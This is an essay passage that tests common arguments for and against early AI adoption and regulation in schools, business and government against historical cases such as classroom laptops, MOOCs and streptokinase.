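Eduwonk's *AI Did Not Write This*, an early comment on generative AI in American schools, predicts that AI will "over-promise and under-deliver", which it calls "always a safe bet". Reich gives this argument its best support by citing a century of failed predictions. He dismisses the claim that AI is too different for the web to count as a precedent. He says that society gave teenagers a pocket computer connected to most of the world's information, and the effect on education was somewhere between small and harmful.

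That record is good evidence against promises of transformation. It is much weaker evidence that a tool is useless, because a technology can fall far short of its publicity and still be worth having. MOOCs did not replace universities, but they led to Georgia Tech's online master's degree. Pupils in Delhi gained a great deal from teaching software, although it has not replaced teachers. The same argument led some people to conclude, from the plateau in AI adoption that McKinsey reported in 2022, that companies had finished with AI, and they were proved wrong within a year or two.

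The mistake can do political harm. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left has decided AI is something "to hate, to mock, and to ignore", and so has little influence over it. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who expects the left to see this as a "generational mistake". OpenAI has a stake in AI's adoption, but the point holds for anyone who wants strict limits on AI, since it is hard to argue for controls on a technology after dismissing it as a fad.

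Reich writes in Stuff that AI is an arrival technology, which "crashes the party", so schools have to respond. He thinks that by 2035 it may look like the web, which schools continued to welcome, or like mobile phones, which many now keep out. In the meantime he recommends small experiments that differ by subject. A film teacher in California lets pupils use AI for everything from scripts to technical design, because they love making films and won't hand over the enjoyable part. Reich would be far more careful in the year when pupils learn to write essays. He suggests that teachers keep lab reports from about 2022 and compare them with reports written with AI's help.

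### Past alarms were wrong, so this one is

Reich also gives an example of the opposite argument. He told the Ryan Institute that some American educators in the nineteenth century believed civilisation depended on teaching children to diagram sentences. Schools mostly stopped teaching it, and Reich said that if civilisation does collapse, "it's probably not gonna be for the lack of sentence diagramming". He uses the story against the claim that every pupil needs AI skills now. Others use similar stories against people who warn that AI is dangerous.

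Somebody may have prevented a harm that never came, so people who argue this way are wrong to assume that the alarm was false. Thalidomide damaged very few babies in the United States, and a person who knew only the American figures might think Frances Kelsey had worried about nothing when she withheld approval of the drug at the FDA. In West Germany, where it was sold, it harmed thousands of babies.

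The record of alarms is also mixed. Helen Dragas was wrong about the danger of moving slowly at the University of Virginia, while people who worried about Facebook's effect on students were at least partly right. So a list of false alarms is weak evidence that the next alarm is false. It is weakest for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true.

Bostrom writes that this argument could become more persuasive if campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, because people may then take later warnings less seriously. That risk to their credibility is a reason for campaigners to say what evidence would change their minds, and by when, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

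### Governments regulated social media too late

According to Eduwonk, staff behind the White House's early orders on AI thought policy had been "behind the ball on social media". Many people who want early AI regulation make the same comparison. They assume that governments acting earlier on social media would have known what to regulate.

A law written for Facebook in 2005, before it had a news feed, might have regulated the wrong things and missed the features that came later. Bostrom lists a similar danger for AI: hasty rules could create paperwork and slow down useful applications without reducing the serious risks. Pausing too early may also use up the public's patience before a pause is needed.

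The comparison is still useful because the evidence from Facebook's spread among colleges came far too late to guide schools. A government that applied this lesson to AI would collect data from the start, for instance by introducing AI in some courts or hospitals a year before others. It would also avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. Officials could take both steps without guessing which harms will appear.

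### A rival country will go first

In the McKinsey Global Institute's simulation, countries that lead in AI gained an extra 20 to 25% in economic benefits, while developing countries gained 5 to 15%. The discussion paper attributes part of this gap to causes other than late adoption. Wages are lower in developing countries, so replacing labour with machines saves less, and these countries can still raise productivity by copying established methods.

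South Korea was the first to adopt AI textbooks, and its publishers later laid off developers. No country has fallen behind Korea in schooling by waiting. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, countries that adopted technologies long after others suffered badly, but mostly because they kept using those technologies less intensively once they had them.

The argument that delay helps rivals is harder to dismiss when it concerns developers. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development may push the work to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, coming second could be a disaster, and the history of laptops and cotton mills would not apply. The argument assumes that the rival will keep going whatever one's own country does. The rival's advisers can make the same assumption, and two countries that would both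 prefer to go slowly may race because neither believes the other. It therefore matters a great deal whether each can check on the other. Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat on an agreement to pause, or that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. He adds that even the campaign for a pause could intensify the competition by advertising how important AI is.

Waiting while others go first also protects a country only from harms that stay abroad. The United States could watch thalidomide's effects in Europe from a distance, but an AI system that spread out of control could harm countries that had not deployed it.

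### One test for all eight arguments

A simple way to test an argument about AI is to apply it to an older technology whose results are now known. A good argument should count against schools ordering laptops by the hundred thousand in 2007 and universities rushing into MOOCs in 2012, but in favor of doctors using streptokinase in 1973, when the combined trials already showed that it saved lives.

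| Argument | Laptops in 2007 | MOOCs in 2012 | Streptokinase in 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best choice in hindsight* | *Wait for a trial* | *Take time* | *Use it* |
| Waiting means falling behind | Buy | Join | Use it |
| Adoption is inevitable | Buy | Join | Use it |
| One learns only by using | Buy | Join | Use it |
| Delay costs lives | Does not apply | Does not apply | Use it |
| Past alarms were wrong | Buy | Join | Use it |
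| A rival will go first | Buy | Join | Use it |
| Past hype failed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Social media rules came too late | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

Seven of the eight arguments each lead to the same advice whatever the technology. Each is right about only one of the two cases, streptokinase or the laptops, because it doesn't take the technology itself into account. Someone who uses one of these arguments has already decided which kind of case AI is.

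The argument that "delay costs lives" is stronger because it applies only where lives are at stake. But it would also have supported using thalidomide, so it needs evidence that the treatment works and is safe.

The other historical slogans also become better arguments once somebody adds the missing fact, though the fact then provides most of the support and the slogan adds little. "Waiting means falling behind" becomes a serious argument for an online shop that can show that customers who leave rarely return. "Past hype failed" becomes one for a school whose pilot found that pupils don't use the software.

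### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

No earlier case matches AI closely, and five differences affect whether it makes sense to wait.

AI needs little new hardware, so an office can subscribe to a service for a month and lose little if it cancels. Peru, by contrast, had to pay for its laptops before it knew whether they helped. The costs of AI come later, and about a fifth of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said that running costs, including charges for each use, had limited their use of it.

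AI also improves very quickly. Companies that built custom systems around the models of 2022 paid for features that newer products include as standard, and some skills their staff learned became useless. This favours delaying anything expensive and specific to one model. But users who wait also give up more each year as the tools improve, and for cheap uses this loss may soon outweigh the savings.

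People use AI before their institutions do. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. In schools, pupils' use of AI can do damage and change how teachers teach, even if the school is waiting to adopt it. A high school teacher in Chicago, whose wife interviewed Reich for the Ryan Institute, now has pupils write essays by hand in class because he can't trust homework. That takes time from teaching. He and his colleagues also pay out of their own pockets for software that replays how a pupil typed a document, but pupils get round it by retyping ChatGPT's essay at a believable speed. Reich thinks American pupils may be doing millions of minutes less homework.

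Tests show that AI models can answer hard exam questions and write working software. Film in 1922 could not do a pupil's work, and the laptops of 2007 came without evidence that they could teach anything. Nearly a third of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with AI coding tools. These abilities make comparisons with failed school technology less convincing, especially for tasks with answers people can check. They do not guarantee that organisations will benefit, as the profit figures show.

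Some of the possible harms from AI can't be undone. A school can take back phones, and a government can stop paying for textbooks, but no later decision would reverse the harm if an AI system helped someone release a new disease or escaped human control. In most of the cases in this history, people corrected their mistakes within a few years, which is reassuring only about harms that can be reversed.

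### Using AI and developing it

Most of these differences concern people who use AI, while the danger of irreversible harm comes mainly from developing more powerful systems and from the most dangerous uses. Arguments about AI often switch between the two issues. A hospital that delays buying an AI tool for reading scans does not slow the arrival of superintelligence, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is not a reason for a school to buy chatbots. A pause in training more powerful models would still let people use existing ones, so a company could support the pause and adopt AI immediately.

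Adopting AI and developing it are connected, because customers' payments help fund the next generation of models. But one customer's share is tiny, so a school that refuses AI to make the world safer gives up whatever benefit it would have had and makes almost no difference to safety. A decision about development is more like the FDA's, because one choice affects everybody.

The historical cases are much better evidence about adoption than about development. The cases of mills, laptops and MOOCs show how organisations learn to use a technology that somebody else has made. Drug approval and the models of slowing a technology are the most relevant to development, but drug regulators could test a drug on volunteers without putting everybody else at risk, an advantage that AI laboratories lack.

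### How much institutions can slow AI down

The sharpest disagreement is about whether AI's effects will depend on how fast organisations adjust, as electricity's did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than the speed of progress in AI does. They reject both the technological determinist view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, so institutions hardly matter, and the opposite view that existing professions and rules are fixed and technology will fit around them.

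Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of the status quo replies only that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. The history of streptokinase supports them, since the ISIS-2 trial tested the drug conclusively within a few years, after decades of smaller trials.

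Some critics of delaying AI accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when keeping things as they are becomes the goal. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. In both cases, caution harms people who are hard to identify, as it did when new drugs were approved late.

The view that AI is a normal technology rests on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word allows for enormous change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer known as oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool that people have to fit into their work.

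The best argument for expecting faster change is that AI could do the work of adapting organisations to it. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a capable AI agent can itself read a company's procedures, write new software and train the staff. If AI also takes over AI research, it may improve faster than any earlier technology. Old organisations need not reform, either, because new ones can replace them. Almost all the productivity growth in French cotton spinning came from productive new mills driving out less productive old ones.

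Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI can automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat such tests as models improve, and they should, because results on AI go out of date within months.

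Even Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. The French cotton industry also took more than 30 years to replace its inefficient mills, although the replacements were far more productive. AI companies can start operating much faster than mills could, so 30 years is probably too high an estimate for AI.

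The surveys don't yet show new organisations overtaking the old. Tinkoff and colleagues found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of large organisations using AI agents widely in at least one part of their business rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. The closest parallel to the new cotton mills is the small software firms in Ramp's data that spent heavily on AI and grew quickly. If firms like them start taking customers from large competitors in banking, law or insurance, those who expect faster change will have a much stronger case.
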